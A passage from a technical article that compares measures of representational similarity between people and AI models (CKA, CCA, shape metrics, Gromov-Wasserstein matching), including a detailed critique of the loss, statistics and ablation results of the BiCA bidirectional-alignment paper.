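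CKA is unchanged by rotating or scaling a whole representation, but stretching one dimension lowers it. If the two human dimensions have equal variance, the stretched code has a CKA of 0.71. If a person uses 16 dimensions of equal variance and the AI stretches one of them far beyond the rest, CKA falls to 0.25, but every canonical correlation is still 1.

To compare the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. For each layer in one copy, they checked whether the most similar layer in another copy was at the same depth. Random guessing would be right about one time in ten.

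| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

The mean canonical correlation did worse than guessing, so something other than the layers' content must have affected it, probably their differing widths. In transformers, where all layers had the same width, every measure did reasonably well, and the mean squared canonical correlation was among the best. The experiment is good evidence against using plain CCA on very wide layers but doesn't show that CCA fails in general. The test also assumes that layers at the same depth should match, which is sensible for copies of one network but has no equivalent for a person and a network.

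### From CCA to rotation-only matching

CCA and measures that respect distances are two ends of a continuum. Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, whiten each representation only partly, multiplying the centred data by

$$\alpha I + (1-\alpha)\,(X^\top X)^{-1/2}.$$

They then scale each result to unit size, rotate one to fit the other as closely as possible, and report the remaining angle between them. At $\alpha = 0$ the whitening is complete, and the cosine of the angle is the mean canonical correlation. At $\alpha = 1$ there is no whitening, so the comparison ignores only rotations, reflections and overall size, which makes it Procrustes matching. The angle between the stretched code and the human one is 0° at $\alpha = 0$ and 45° at $\alpha = 1$. Soft matching between networks of equal size is stricter still, because it allows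 only reorderings of the units.

Using the angle also makes the score a true distance, so two systems that are both close to a third cannot be far from each other. The raw CCA and CKA scores don't guarantee this, which matters when researchers sort many networks or brains into groups.

Intermediate values of $\alpha$ act like regularised (ridge) CCA, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to each variance before whitening. Ordinary whitening scales every direction up to variance 1, including directions with almost no variance, which may be mostly noise in brain recordings. Adding $\lambda$ limits this scaling. If both human dimensions have variance 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.01, the scores for the stretched code change from 1 and 1 to 0.995 and 0.10, because the AI's shrunken dimension has a variance of only 0.0001. The result therefore depends on $\lambda$. DuPre and Poline note that tuning such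 settings makes it easier to carry representations from one system to another but harder to interpret the similarity score. Researchers who report regularised CCA should therefore explain how they chose $\lambda$, and preferably show the score for several values.

### Deep CCA

All these methods detect only linear relations. If a person's values for three objects are −1, 0 and 1 and a network's are 1, 0 and 1, the correlation is zero, even though squaring the person's values gives the network's exactly. Deep CCA, which Galen Andrew and colleagues introduced in 2013, can detect nonlinear relations like this one. It passes each set of representations through a separate neural network and trains these two networks to maximise the sum of the canonical correlations between their outputs. The gradient passes back through the whitening and the singular values into both of them.

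This flexibility makes a high score less informative, because two large enough networks can memorise the training inputs and assign matching outputs to each pair. Each training batch must also contain many more inputs than the networks have output dimensions, because small batches produce high correlations by chance.

### High correlations from pure noise

Linear CCA has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because it picks the best of infinitely many combinations and some of them will fit by luck. Suppose the human and AI data are independent noise, so every true correlation is zero. With $a = p/n$ and $b = q/n$, and $a + b$ below 1, the largest squared canonical correlation in a big sample approaches

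$$\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{b(1-a)}\right)^2.$$

Johnstone (2008), in *Multivariate analysis and Jacobi ensembles*, credits the underlying result to Kenneth Wachter's work of 1980, and Bykhovskaya and Gorin give the same formula in different notation. They state it for Gaussian noise. Yang (2020), in *Sample canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional random vectors*, shows that the behaviour of the largest correlation carries over to other distributions if extreme values are rare enough. The formula gives these values:

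| Dimensions on each side | Inputs | Largest correlation from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 100 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1,000 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 66 | 1,854 | 0.37 |

Actual maxima in small samples tend to be slightly lower. The last row has the size of the THINGS embedding, so a canonical correlation of 0.37 between that embedding and 66 dimensions of a network would not be evidence that they are related. Once $p + q$ reaches $n$, some linear combinations of the two sets of variables correlate perfectly. With 60 voxels, 60 network units and the 100 images that the THINGS participants saw repeatedly, at least 21 canonical correlations equal 1 regardless of the data.

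Noise affects all the correlations, not only the largest. Bykhovskaya and Gorin simulated independent data with 100 and 150 dimensions and 500 samples. The formula gives a largest correlation of 0.86 for these data, and the average squared correlation should be about 0.3. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that the usual estimate of CKA is also too high in small samples. For two independent sets of noise with 1,000 equally variable dimensions and 100 inputs, linear CKA is about 0.91. An unbiased estimator corrects for this.

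Noise can also hide a real relation. Suppose only one true correlation is nonzero. With 16 dimensions on each side and 100 inputs, Bykhovskaya and Gorin's results imply that a true correlation below about 0.44 does not raise the largest measured correlation above the level expected from noise alone. A true correlation of 0.5 gives a measured value of about 0.74, almost the same as the 0.73 from noise. With 1,000 inputs, the same true correlation gives 0.52, and the noise level is 0.25.

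Inflated correlations are common in studies that use CCA to relate brain measurements to behaviour or symptoms. *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares* collected 100 analyses from 31 publications. The number of samples per feature alone explained 83 per cent of the variation in the reported correlations, and most of the results were compatible with true values anywhere from 0 to about 0.5. *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* repeated an influential analysis of brain connectivity and symptoms and found canonical correlations of 0.99 and 0.98, which fell to about zero on held-out people.

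### Guarding against overfitting

The most direct check is to fit the weights on one set of inputs, apply them unchanged to a held-out set, and calculate the correlations there. For unrelated systems, these correlations are close to zero on average. THINGS images should be split by object, because the 8,740 photographs show only 720 objects, and a test on new photographs of objects used in fitting would be too easy.

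A permutation test shuffles the rows of one table to break the pairing, then reruns the analysis, and does this many times. The original correlation counts as evidence of a relation only if it exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones. Each rerun must include every step that used the pairing. In the depression study, this included selecting the 150 connectivity measures, out of about 30,000, that correlated best with symptoms. The original study had made a similar selection but left it out of its significance test, which made its results look stronger than they were. Passing the test shows that some relation exists, and the held-out correlation measures its strength.

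Regularisation and reducing the number of dimensions also help. Going from 16 dimensions to 4 at 100 inputs lowers the noise level from 0.73 to 0.39, but it may discard something the systems share. More data avoids that risk. *Multivariate brain-behaviour associations in psychiatric disorders* cites recommended minimums of 10, 42 and 50 participants per feature. Ten looks too low. With 32 features in total, it means 320 participants, and the formula still gives 0.44 for pure noise, compared with 0.20 at 50 per feature. In data from the UK Biobank, a large health study, *Replicability of multivariate brain-behaviour associations depends on clinical profile* reports that at least 487 people were needed for held-out correlations to exceed those from shuffled data.

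### CCA without pairs

Ben-Ari, Talmon and Shaham (2026), in *Unpaired Canonical Correlation Analysis*, proposed a way to run CCA without paired data. Their method whitens each dataset, clusters its points and represents them by the cluster centres. It then looks for the one-to-one matching of centres that makes the two datasets' tables of dot products between centres agree best, and runs ordinary CCA on the matched centres as if they were true pairs. To make the result more stable, it repeats the clustering several times and pools the matches.

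The ideal matching would maximise the sum of the canonical correlations, but searching for it directly is too slow. Maximising the sum of their squares turns the search into a quadratic assignment problem, for which good approximate solvers exist. Ben-Ari and colleagues prove that both criteria select the same matching if the best one also has the highest value for every partial sum (the largest correlation, the sum of the two largest, and so on). They show that this condition holds when one dataset is a rotated copy of the other, and that it almost always holds against a random matching when the dataset is large. But a random matching is easy to rule out, and the greater risk is selecting a wrong matching that fits nearly as well as the true one.

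To test the method, they hid the true pairs during training and then measured the correlation of the top two components on them, for a maximum total of 2:

| Data | Without pairs | With pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, three pairs of descriptions | 1.24, 1.42 and 1.96 | 1.98, 1.99 and 1.99 |
| Two kinds of measurement on single cells | 1.76 | 1.85 |
| Images and captions (COCO) | 1.37 | 1.77 |
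| Images and captions (Flickr) | 0.75 | 1.57 |

The improvement is large on the two image-caption datasets, where the best rival method reached only 0.17 and 0.03. It is smaller for recognising digits in one description after training on the other. For the two descriptions with a total of 1.24, accuracy was 29 per cent without paired data and 56 per cent with it.

None of these datasets contains brain recordings or similarity judgments, for which whitening may be a particular problem. Whitening removes differences in spread between directions, and these differences are often the best clue to how the directions in two systems correspond. If both datasets were Gaussian, whitening would turn them into identical round clouds, and every rotation of one onto the other would fit equally well. The method therefore needs clusters or other non-Gaussian structure that survives whitening. Images of distinct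 kinds of objects may provide this structure, but noisy fMRI responses to a single presentation of each image might not.

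## A training loss that combines the two

W2 does not depend on which input produced which point, and CCA does not depend on how far apart the points lie, so a loss that adds the two might constrain a network better than either would alone. *Co-Alignment* (Li and Song, 2025) proposes such a loss as part of Bidirectional Cognitive Alignment (BiCA), a method for training an AI system and a human partner to adapt to each other, though its experiments use a surrogate network as the partner. The paper is one of 48 accepted by Agents4Science 2025, a conference for research that AI systems help to carry out. Language models reviewed every complete submission, and a human expert also assessed the 79 with the highest scores.

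### The five components of BiCA

The main task, MapTalk, takes place on an 8×8 grid with obstacles. The AI has to reach a goal but sees only the 3×3 patch around it and the direction it is facing. The surrogate human sees the whole map and sends short messages, such as a compass direction or a number from 1 to 4. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, while each step subtracts 1, each collision 5, and each message token 0.05. Reaching the goal in 20 steps with 40 tokens and no collisions therefore earns 28 points. Each episode lasts at most 80 steps.

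BiCA has five components:

- The AI policy is a network with a memory of earlier steps. It takes in the AI's view and the human's latest message and chooses between forward, left, right and stay.
- The surrogate human also has a memory. It takes in the map, the AI's message and any hint from the instructor, and it picks its own message from a table of conventions.
- The message generator turns a summary of the situation into a code, which determines how likely the AI is to send each message. The summary covers the state of the task, the AI's uncertainty about its next action, recent errors and the trend in reward.
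- The mapper $T$ converts the surrogate's latent representation, $z^H$, into the AI's latent space, where it can be compared with the AI's own representation, $z^A$.
- The instructor decides at each step whether to send the surrogate a hint.

The surrogate adapts by revising its table, with a 10 per cent chance of a revision each time a message or hint arrives. Li and Song also deliberately add errors to its behaviour, for example by changing 5 per cent of its message tokens at random.

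### The full loss

The whole system has one loss with six terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_A\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^A\|\pi^A_0)-\tau_A\big]_+ + \lambda_H\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^H\|\pi^H_0)-\tau_H\big]_+ + \beta\mathcal{L}_{\text{IB}} + \mu\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} + \kappa\mathcal{L}_{\text{teach}}.$$

The task term trains both the AI and the surrogate with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning method. It makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected, and it limits the size of each update.

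The two terms with square brackets limit how far each partner's behaviour drifts from its starting policy, $\pi_0$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the drift, and the brackets turn negative values into zero, so drift within the budget $\tau$ adds nothing to the loss. Suppose a policy starts by choosing its four actions equally often and later chooses one of them 40 per cent of the time and the others 20 per cent each. The divergence is 0.054, so with a budget of 0.03 the penalty applies to the remaining 0.024. The weight $\lambda$ rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under.

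$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IB}}$ keeps the AI's messages simple. It is zero if the AI sends the same mix of messages whatever the code is, and it grows as the messages carry more information about the code. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{teach}}$ is the share of steps at which the instructor intervenes.

The remaining term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$, combines optimal transport and CCA. Li and Song report testing values of 0, 0.05 and 0.1 for its weight $\mu$.

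### The representation term as printed

The formula in the paper is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = W_2^2\big(P(z^H),\,P(T(z^H))\big) + \big(1-\rho_{\text{CCA}}(z^H,z^A)\big),$$

where $P$ stands for the distribution of a set of representations. The two representations $z^H$ and $z^A$ come from the same moment of the same episode, so the data are paired, as CCA requires. Li and Song describe the term as reducing "distributional and linear mismatches between human and agent latents".

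The transport part cannot reduce a mismatch with the AI, because it compares the human representations only with a transformed copy of themselves. If the mapper $T$ changes nothing, this part is zero, whatever the AI's representations look like. Suppose the human codes for three inputs are 0, 2 and 4 and the AI's codes are 10, 12 and 14. The correct mapper adds 10 to each human code, but the printed formula gives 100 for that mapper and zero for one that changes nothing. The distance is also undefined unless the two latent spaces have the same number of dimensions.

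The correlation part of the loss depends on the AI's representations but not on the mapper $T$, so it gives $T$ no gradient. The other part trains $T$ only to preserve the distribution of human representations, so neither part moves $T$ towards the AI's latent space.

The correlation part could still train the networks that produce $z^H$ and $z^A$, as deep CCA trains two networks to give correlated outputs. But Li and Song update one component at a time while holding the others fixed, and in their outline of the algorithm, $\mu$ appears only in the mapper's update. The correlation part is constant during that update, so it doesn't train any component under this procedure.

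If the actual code does pass gradients to both networks, the effect depends on whether $\rho_{\text{CCA}}$ is the largest canonical correlation or an average, which the paper doesn't specify. If it is the largest, one shared feature is enough to bring this part of the loss to zero. For example, both partners could encode whether an obstacle is directly ahead of the AI and have nothing else in common.

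The AI policy chooses its actions from the hidden state of its recurrent network, but a separate network without memory computes $z^A$ from the same inputs. A strong correlation between $z^A$ and $z^H$ therefore doesn't establish that this hidden state resembles the surrogate's. The output of $T$ also doesn't appear in the equations for the two policies, the message generator or the instructor, so according to these equations, even a perfect mapper would not change how the AI moves on the grid.

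### Misprint or method

The formula may be a misprint. Li and Song say that $T$ transforms human representations into the AI's latent space for comparison, which requires $z^A$ on the other side. However, they use the same expression to define representational compatibility, one of their measures for evaluating BiCA, and it appears in both the September and November versions. That makes a one-off typo less likely, although they could have copied the mistake from one equation to the other.

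Code would settle the question, but the paper doesn't link to any. According to Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions*, AI agents audited the codebases that authors submitted to the conference, so an implementation may exist. It might also differ from the equations in other ways. The algorithm outline lists $T$ as an input to each simulated episode without explaining its role, and the mapper and the message generator have the same symbol for their parameters. If they do share parameters, training the mapper would also change the AI's messages.

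### A repaired term that still reverses every input

The natural repair is to replace the first $z^H$ with $z^A$:

$$W_2^2\big(P(z^A),\,P(T(z^H))\big).$$

The mapper now has to reproduce the distribution of the AI's representations. For the codes 0, 2 and 4 and their counterparts 10, 12 and 14, adding 10 brings the cost to zero, and doing nothing costs 100. But W2 still ignores the pairing, and the correlation part does not make up for this. Take four inputs that the human and the AI encode in opposite order:

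| Input | Human code | AI code | Output if $T$ changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 3 | −3 |
| B | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| D | 3 | −3 | 3 |

If $T$ leaves its inputs unchanged, its outputs and the AI's codes are the same set of numbers, so the transport cost is zero. The correlation between the human and AI codes is −1, which CCA turns into 1 by flipping the sign of one side, so the correlation part is also zero. The loss is at its minimum, yet $T$ sends A to −3, the AI's code for D.

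A canonical correlation of 1 means that some linear map takes the human codes to the AI's, but $T$ need not be that map. Applying the mapper before computing the correlation, as in $\rho_{\text{CCA}}(T(z^H), z^A)$, would not help if $T$ is linear, because invertible linear maps don't change canonical correlations. Li and Song's variants include both linear and two-layer mappers. A two-layer mapper could change the correlation, but the correlation could still be 1 with every input reversed, as it is here.

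The example doesn't depend on the codes being symmetric around zero. Suppose D has a human code of 5 and an AI code of −5, and the other codes stay the same. Leaving the codes unchanged now gives a transport cost of 2, so the transport part does penalize it. But a nonlinear mapper can reduce the cost to zero by sending −3 to −5 and 5 to 3 while leaving −1 and 1 alone. All four inputs are still mapped to the wrong codes. A more flexible mapper has more ways to match the distribution without matching the individual inputs.

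### Adding a paired error

Since the pairs are already available for CCA, the loss could include the paired error:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|z^A_i-T(z^H_i)\big\|^2.$$

In the original four-input example, this is the only quantity that separates the wrong mapper from the right one:

| Mapper | Repaired transport part | Correlation part | Paired error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T(z)=z$ | 0 | 0 | 20 |
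| $T(z)=-z$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A small amount of paired error may not be enough, however. Suppose the mapper multiplies every human code by a number $c$, and the paired error has weight $\gamma$ relative to the transport part. The two together are

$$5(1-|c|)^2+5\gamma(1+c)^2.$$

The best value is $c=-1$, where both terms are zero. If training starts at $c=1$ and $\gamma$ is 0.5, gradient descent lowers $c$ to 1/3 and stops there, with a loss of 6.67. To reach $-1$, $c$ would have to pass through 0, where the loss is higher, at 7.5. This barrier disappears only when $\gamma$ is above 1. One remedy is to fit $T$ by ordinary regression on the pairs first and then add the transport term.

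The transport part would still be useful in MapTalk because the pairs are unlikely to match exactly. If they did, the paired error would be zero, and so would W2 squared, which can never exceed it. The surrogate sees the whole map while the AI sees nine squares, and each receives the other's messages, so similar human representations can occur alongside quite different AI ones. As with noisy brain recordings, the paired error alone would then favour averaged outputs, and the transport part would counteract this.

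Any such combination is also sensitive to scale. Making all the representations ten times larger makes W2 squared a hundred times larger, while the correlation part always stays between 0 and 1. The balance set by a single weight $\mu$ therefore depends on the arbitrary scale of the representations. If the loss also trains the networks that produce the representations, training can reduce W2 squared by shrinking every representation, without changing the correlations. Fixing the variance of the AI's representations would prevent this.

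### Results on the grid task

Li and Song compared BiCA with a baseline in which only the AI adapts:

| Measure | BiCA | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 85.5% | 70.3% |
| Average steps | 53.8 | 59.7 |
| Representation alignment | 76.4% | 30.1% |
| Protocol convergence | 84.3% | 19.5% |
| Teaching effectiveness | 91.2% | 45.3% |
| Bidirectional alignment score | 68.9% | 56.5% |
| Cognitive complementarity | 82.2% | 56.3% |

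The success rate is the easiest of these to interpret, and a gain of 15 percentage points is large. But the baseline lacks the learned messages, the mapper and the instructor, and its surrogate's behaviour is fixed. Any of these differences could explain the gain. The most likely explanation is that the partner who can see the map learns to give better directions, which doesn't require aligned representations. Isolating the contribution of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ would require comparing full BiCA with the same system without that term.

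The statistical evidence is also weaker than the paper claims. Li and Song report $p<0.001$ for every comparison and list five random seeds for the main experiments and three for baseline comparisons. If their standard deviations describe variation between those runs, a standard t-test gives a $p$-value of about 0.006 for the success rate. The difference is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller $p$-values they report must come from a calculation they don't describe, perhaps one that treats individual episodes as independent.

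BiCA saves steps mostly because it succeeds more often. If failed episodes run to the 80-step limit, successful ones averaged about 49 steps with BiCA and 51 with the baseline. Both are slow for this grid, where two random squares are only about five moves apart, not counting turns and detours. Each step loses one point and reaching the goal earns 50, so an average successful episode with BiCA scores just above zero.

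The most direct evidence for the combined loss seems to be the increase in representation alignment from 30.1 to 76.4 per cent, which Li and Song attribute to their "Wasserstein-based alignment mechanism". They don't define a measure called representation alignment, but the closest one, representational compatibility, is 1 minus a normalised version of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$. If they used that measure, the increase would not be independent evidence that the representations have become more alike, because a system trained to reduce a loss should do well on a score calculated from it.

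The comparison is harder to interpret because the baseline has no mapper and the paper doesn't specify how the evaluation handles this. If the evaluation leaves the baseline's human representations unchanged, the transport part as printed is zero, its best possible value, and the whole difference must come from the correlation part. If the evaluation uses an untrained mapper, the baseline's low score may reflect only that mapper's random outputs. The baseline's score for teaching effectiveness is also puzzling, since it has no instructor. Its low protocol convergence is less surprising, because it has no protocol learning.

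Representational compatibility is also one of five components averaged in the bidirectional alignment score. The others measure how well the partners predict each other, how much small changes in their messages affect success, how safely they perform in unfamiliar conditions, and how few steps and tokens they need. If compatibility is 76.4 for BiCA and 30.1 for the baseline, it contributes 9.3 of the 12.4 points by which BiCA beats the baseline. The efficiency component is also problematic because its definition requires a success rate of at least 90 per cent, which neither system reached on average.

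Three more results in the paper's abstract need caution. The "46% synergy improvement" is the relative increase in cognitive complementarity, which combines synergy with a measure of how different the partners are. The abstract also reports 23 per cent better robustness in unfamiliar conditions and an 84 per cent advantage over handcrafted messages, but the results sections contain no data for either comparison.

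### The CCA correlation of 0.681

The second experiment, Latent Navigator, uses a network that compresses pictures of simple shapes into a latent space of 16 numbers and can turn points in that space back into pictures. The AI displays the space as a two-dimensional map and suggests regions to explore. The surrogate clicks on points, the network turns them into pictures, and a hidden scoring function rates them. Li and Song report a CCA correlation of 0.681 between human and AI representations, with a standard deviation of 0.112, over 10 sessions of 100 interactions each. They interpret this as "meaningful alignment".

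They don't explain how they computed it, and the interpretation depends on that. With 16 dimensions on each side, unrelated data would give roughly these values:

| Calculation | Expected from noise |
|---|---|
| Largest correlation within a session of 100 | 0.73 |
| Average of all 16 correlations within a session | 0.35 |
| Largest correlation over all 1,000 interactions | 0.25 |
| Average of all 16 correlations over all 1,000 interactions | 0.11 |

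If 0.681 is the largest correlation in each session, averaged over sessions, it is no evidence of a relation. On the other three readings, it is well above the noise level. The standard deviation suggests one value per session, which would leave only the first two readings. Successive clicks in a session probably land near one another or near the AI's suggestions, so they are not independent. Such points tend to produce higher correlations by chance, so the true noise levels may be higher than those in the table.

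A simple check would be to pair the surrogate's representations from one session with the AI's from another and repeat the calculation. This would keep the structure within each session but break the correspondence between the two systems. The correlation before training would also be useful to know, because both systems respond to points from the same 16-dimensional space and even untrained networks might produce correlated representations. Unlike the grid task, this experiment has no baseline, so it can't show that BiCA raised the correlation.

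### The ablation study

Li and Song ran an ablation study, which removes or changes one part of a system at a time to find out what each part contributes. They tested 15 variants of BiCA on the grid task, including one without the representation term and one with a high weight on it, a comparison that the baseline could not provide. But success ranged from 3.1 to 15.6 per cent across the variants, compared with 85.5 per cent in the main experiment.

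The individual changes can't plausibly explain such a collapse. The variants include both tighter and looser budgets, and both smaller and larger hidden layers. For a change in either direction to ruin performance, the original setting would have to be almost exactly optimal. The baseline also succeeded 70.3 per cent of the time without the mapper, the instructor or the learned messages, so removing the representation term alone should not reduce success to 3.1 per cent. The ablation runs probably used much less training or some other unreported setting. The table lacks the row needed for a fair comparison, which is unmodified BiCA under the same conditions.

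The number of test episodes is also in doubt. Li and Song state that each variant had 100 episodes for each of five seeds, but they list only three seeds for the ablations. All 15 success rates are multiples of 1/32. None of them is possible with 500 episodes, which would give multiples of 0.2 per cent, or with 300. The variant without the representation term appears to have succeeded once in 32 attempts, and the variant with a high weight twice.

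A heatmap in the September version, which should show the same results as the table, gives different values. Converted to successes out of 32, some of the differences are:

| Variant | Table | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| No representation term | 1 | 3 |
| High weight on the representation term | 2 | 5 |
| Tight budgets | 2 | 5 |
| Loose budgets | 5 | 3 |
| No cost for instructor hints | 5 | 2 |
| Small message code | 2 | 0 |

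Tight and loose budgets rank in opposite orders in the table and the heatmap, and Li and Song base their conclusion that loose budgets help on the table. A high weight on the representation term beats omitting the term, but only by one episode in the table and two in the heatmap.

Chance could easily produce differences this small. If each variant had 32 episodes, the table contains 43 successes in 480 attempts, or 9 per cent. If every variant had the same chance of success, the 15 success counts would have a variance of about 2.6, and their actual variance is 2.4. The table therefore provides no evidence that any of the changes mattered, and it can't support the paper's conclusion that exploration and regularisation matter more than network size.

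The alignment scores don't help either. In the table, both the bidirectional alignment score and cognitive complementarity are exactly 0.500 for the two variants that change the representation term and the two that change the cost of hints. No other variant scores 0.500 on either measure. This looks like a default value the program filled in when it had not calculated the score. The heatmap does contain ordinary alignment scores for the two representation variants, 0.334 without the term and 0.343 with a high weight on it. But that score includes the loss itself, and the difference is small compared with the range of 0.298 to 0.343 across all the variants.

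A useful ablation would compare three versions of BiCA trained under identical conditions: the full method, one without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$, and one with the repaired term and paired error. With 500 independent episodes per version, a difference of about five percentage points would be detectable at success rates near 80 per cent, but several seeds would also be needed because training runs vary. Another useful check would be to count how often $T$ maps a human representation closer to the AI representation from the same moment than to any other AI representation. This would reveal a reversed code even when the loss is zero.

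### Adaptation in both directions

Li and Song see BiCA as an alternative to training methods in which only the AI changes. They argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs, treats human preferences as fixed and close to optimal. In their view, a chess grandmaster working with an engine does best when each learns from the other's strengths. They conclude that their results challenge the assumption that alignment requires AI to conform to human cognition.

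The general idea has support outside this experiment. *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, which draws on a review of more than 400 papers, argues that alignment research should cover how people adapt to AI as well as how AI adapts to people. People change how they work when they get a new tool, and a theory that treats them as fixed leaves this out.

BiCA's results are weak evidence for the idea, however, because the "human" is a network trained by reinforcement learning on the same kind of reward as the AI. Li and Song acknowledge this and call for tests with human participants. They also note that their messages come from small fixed vocabularies, their gridworlds are simple, and calculating W2 and CCA during training may take too much compute for large models. Their episodes last at most 80 steps, so the experiments can't show how two partners would influence each other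 over months.

They also raise the ethical problem of AI systems that actively shape human behaviour, and describe the KL budgets as a technical limit on that influence. A computer can use the surrogate's action probabilities to calculate its drift and apply a penalty when the drift grows too large. Nobody can read a person's action probabilities, and a penalty in the loss cannot directly constrain how a person changes. With a real partner, the limit would have to apply to the AI's messages and the instructor's hints, and researchers would have to measure from the person's behaviour how much the messages and hints had changed that person.

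## Matching representations by their internal distances alone

W2 requires a shared space and ordinary CCA requires paired data, but the Gromov-Wasserstein distance requires neither. It uses one dissimilarity matrix from each system to find the transport plan that best preserves distances, so that items far apart in one system are matched to items similarly far apart in the other. This form of optimal transport can match the two triangles with sides 3, 4 and 5 from the first section without labels showing which corner represents the dog.

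### The Gromov-Wasserstein objective

Let $D_{ij}$ be the distance between items $i$ and $j$ in the human stand-in, and $D'_{kl}$ the distance between items $k$ and $l$ in the network. As before, $P_{ik}$ is the weight that moves from $i$ to $k$, and every row and column of $P$ has a fixed total. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which Facundo Mémoli set out in a 2011 paper on matching objects, is

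$$\mathrm{GW} = \min_{P} \sum_{i,j,k,l} (D_{ij} - D'_{kl})^2\, P_{ik}P_{jl}.$$

Each term takes two items from the person, $i$ and $j$, and two from the network, $k$ and $l$, and compares the distance between $i$ and $j$ with the distance between $k$ and $l$. The term is weighted by how strongly the plan matches $i$ to $k$ and $j$ to $l$. No term compares a human coordinate with a network coordinate, so the two spaces can have different axes and different numbers of dimensions.

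Suppose there are three items, and in both systems A and B are 1 apart, A and C are 2 apart, and B and C are 2.5 apart. Matching each item to itself costs nothing. Swapping B and C compares the distance of 1 with the distance of 2 and the other way round, so two of the three distances are off by 1. The sum counts each pair of items in both orders, which gives a total squared error of 4, and each term has a weight of 1/3 × 1/3. The cost is therefore 4/9. The six possible one-to-one matchings cost the following:

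| Matching | Cost |
|---|---|
| Each item to itself | 0 |
| Swap A and B | 1/9 |
| Swap B and C | 4/9 |
| Shift all three items round, in either direction | 7/9 |
| Swap A and C | 1 |

Of the wrong matchings, the one that swaps A and B fits the distances best, because C is almost equally far from both. If noise in the network's distances put C closer to B than to A, this swap would fit better than the true matching.

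Now suppose that A is 2 away from both B and C in both systems. The triangle then has a mirror symmetry, and swapping B and C leaves the distances unchanged. Both matchings fit equally well, so a better algorithm would not help. Choosing the right one requires information from outside the dissimilarity matrices.

The objective is also closely related to RSA, which computes the correlation between the two distance matrices under the true labels. When the square is expanded, the sums of the $D_{ij}^2$ and $D'^2_{kl}$ terms are the same for every plan, because the row and column totals are fixed, so only the products $D_{ij}D'_{kl}$ depend on the plan. For one-to-one matchings, minimising the Gromov-Wasserstein cost is therefore the same as finding the labels that give the highest Pearson correlation between the matrices. Even if the true labels give a correlation as high as 0.7, the search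 should return a wrong labelling if one reaches 0.75.

### Searching for the cheapest plan

In ordinary transport, the cost of sending $i$ to $k$ is known in advance, but here it depends on where all the other items go, so the problem is no longer a linear program. Trying every matching is infeasible, since even 93 items have more than $10^{144}$ possible matchings.

A search that improves the plan in small steps can also get stuck in a local minimum. In the symmetric triangle, the true matching and the swap both have an objective value of 0, but an equal mix of the two has a value of 1.39, so the search ends up at whichever matching it starts near. With real data, most local minima are poor matchings.

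The usual approach is to smooth out some of the smaller local minima by adding the entropy term from the section on W2, again with weight $\varepsilon$.

1. Start from a table of random numbers, rescaled to have the right row and column totals.
2. Hold this plan fixed and compute a cost for each possible match, $C_{ik} = \sum_{j,l}(D_{ij}-D'_{kl})^2P_{jl}$. The cost is low if the distances from $i$ to the other items resemble the distances from $k$ to their current partners.
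3. Run Sinkhorn's algorithm with these costs to get a new plan.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the plan stops changing.

If the plan starts out evenly spread, the first round effectively matches items by their average distance from everything else. In the triangle with sides 1, 2 and 2.5, this already favours the right answer. But in the symmetric triangle, B and C have the same average distance, so the plan never separates them, however many rounds are run. Starting from random numbers breaks the tie, but it may match B and C the wrong way round.

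In their study of the THINGS objects, Takahashi and colleagues do 500 runs for each comparison, each with its own random start and its own value of $\varepsilon$ between 0.0001 and 0.001. They then calculate the cost of each final plan without the entropy term and keep the plan with the lowest cost. They use the true pairs only at the end, to calculate the matching rate. An item counts as correctly matched if the largest entry in its row of the plan belongs to its true counterpart.

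The lowest-cost plan can be the result of a numerical error. Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, found no usable value of $\varepsilon$ for sets of nine items. Above roughly 0.001, the plan stayed completely uniform. Below that, its entries were so small that the computer rounded them all to zero. A plan that moves no weight has zero cost, so the lowest-cost rule selected these failed runs as perfect matches. Xu and Kanan switched to a solver without the entropy term. Checking that each plan has the right row and column totals would also catch the problem.

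### Colour judgments by people and GPT models

Colour is a good test case because the items are simple and many people can rate them. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) used ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. Participants rated pairs drawn from 93 colours on a scale from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different), and the researchers averaged the ratings within each group.

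They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same task in text form. Each colour appeared as a hex code, the six-character code that web pages use for colours, and each model rated all 4,278 pairs five times. As baselines, the researchers calculated distances in two standard colour spaces. RGB describes a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue, and LAB aims to reflect how different two colours look. Each comparison took 500 runs, as in the THINGS study. (The paper prints the entropy term with the opposite sign, which would favour sharp plans over blurred ones, but both studies used the same software, so this is probably a misprint.)

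The results for each comparison with the typical-vision group were:

| Compared with people with typical colour vision | RSA (rank correlation) | Colours matched, out of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 (91.4%) |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4 (4.3%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 (11.8%) |
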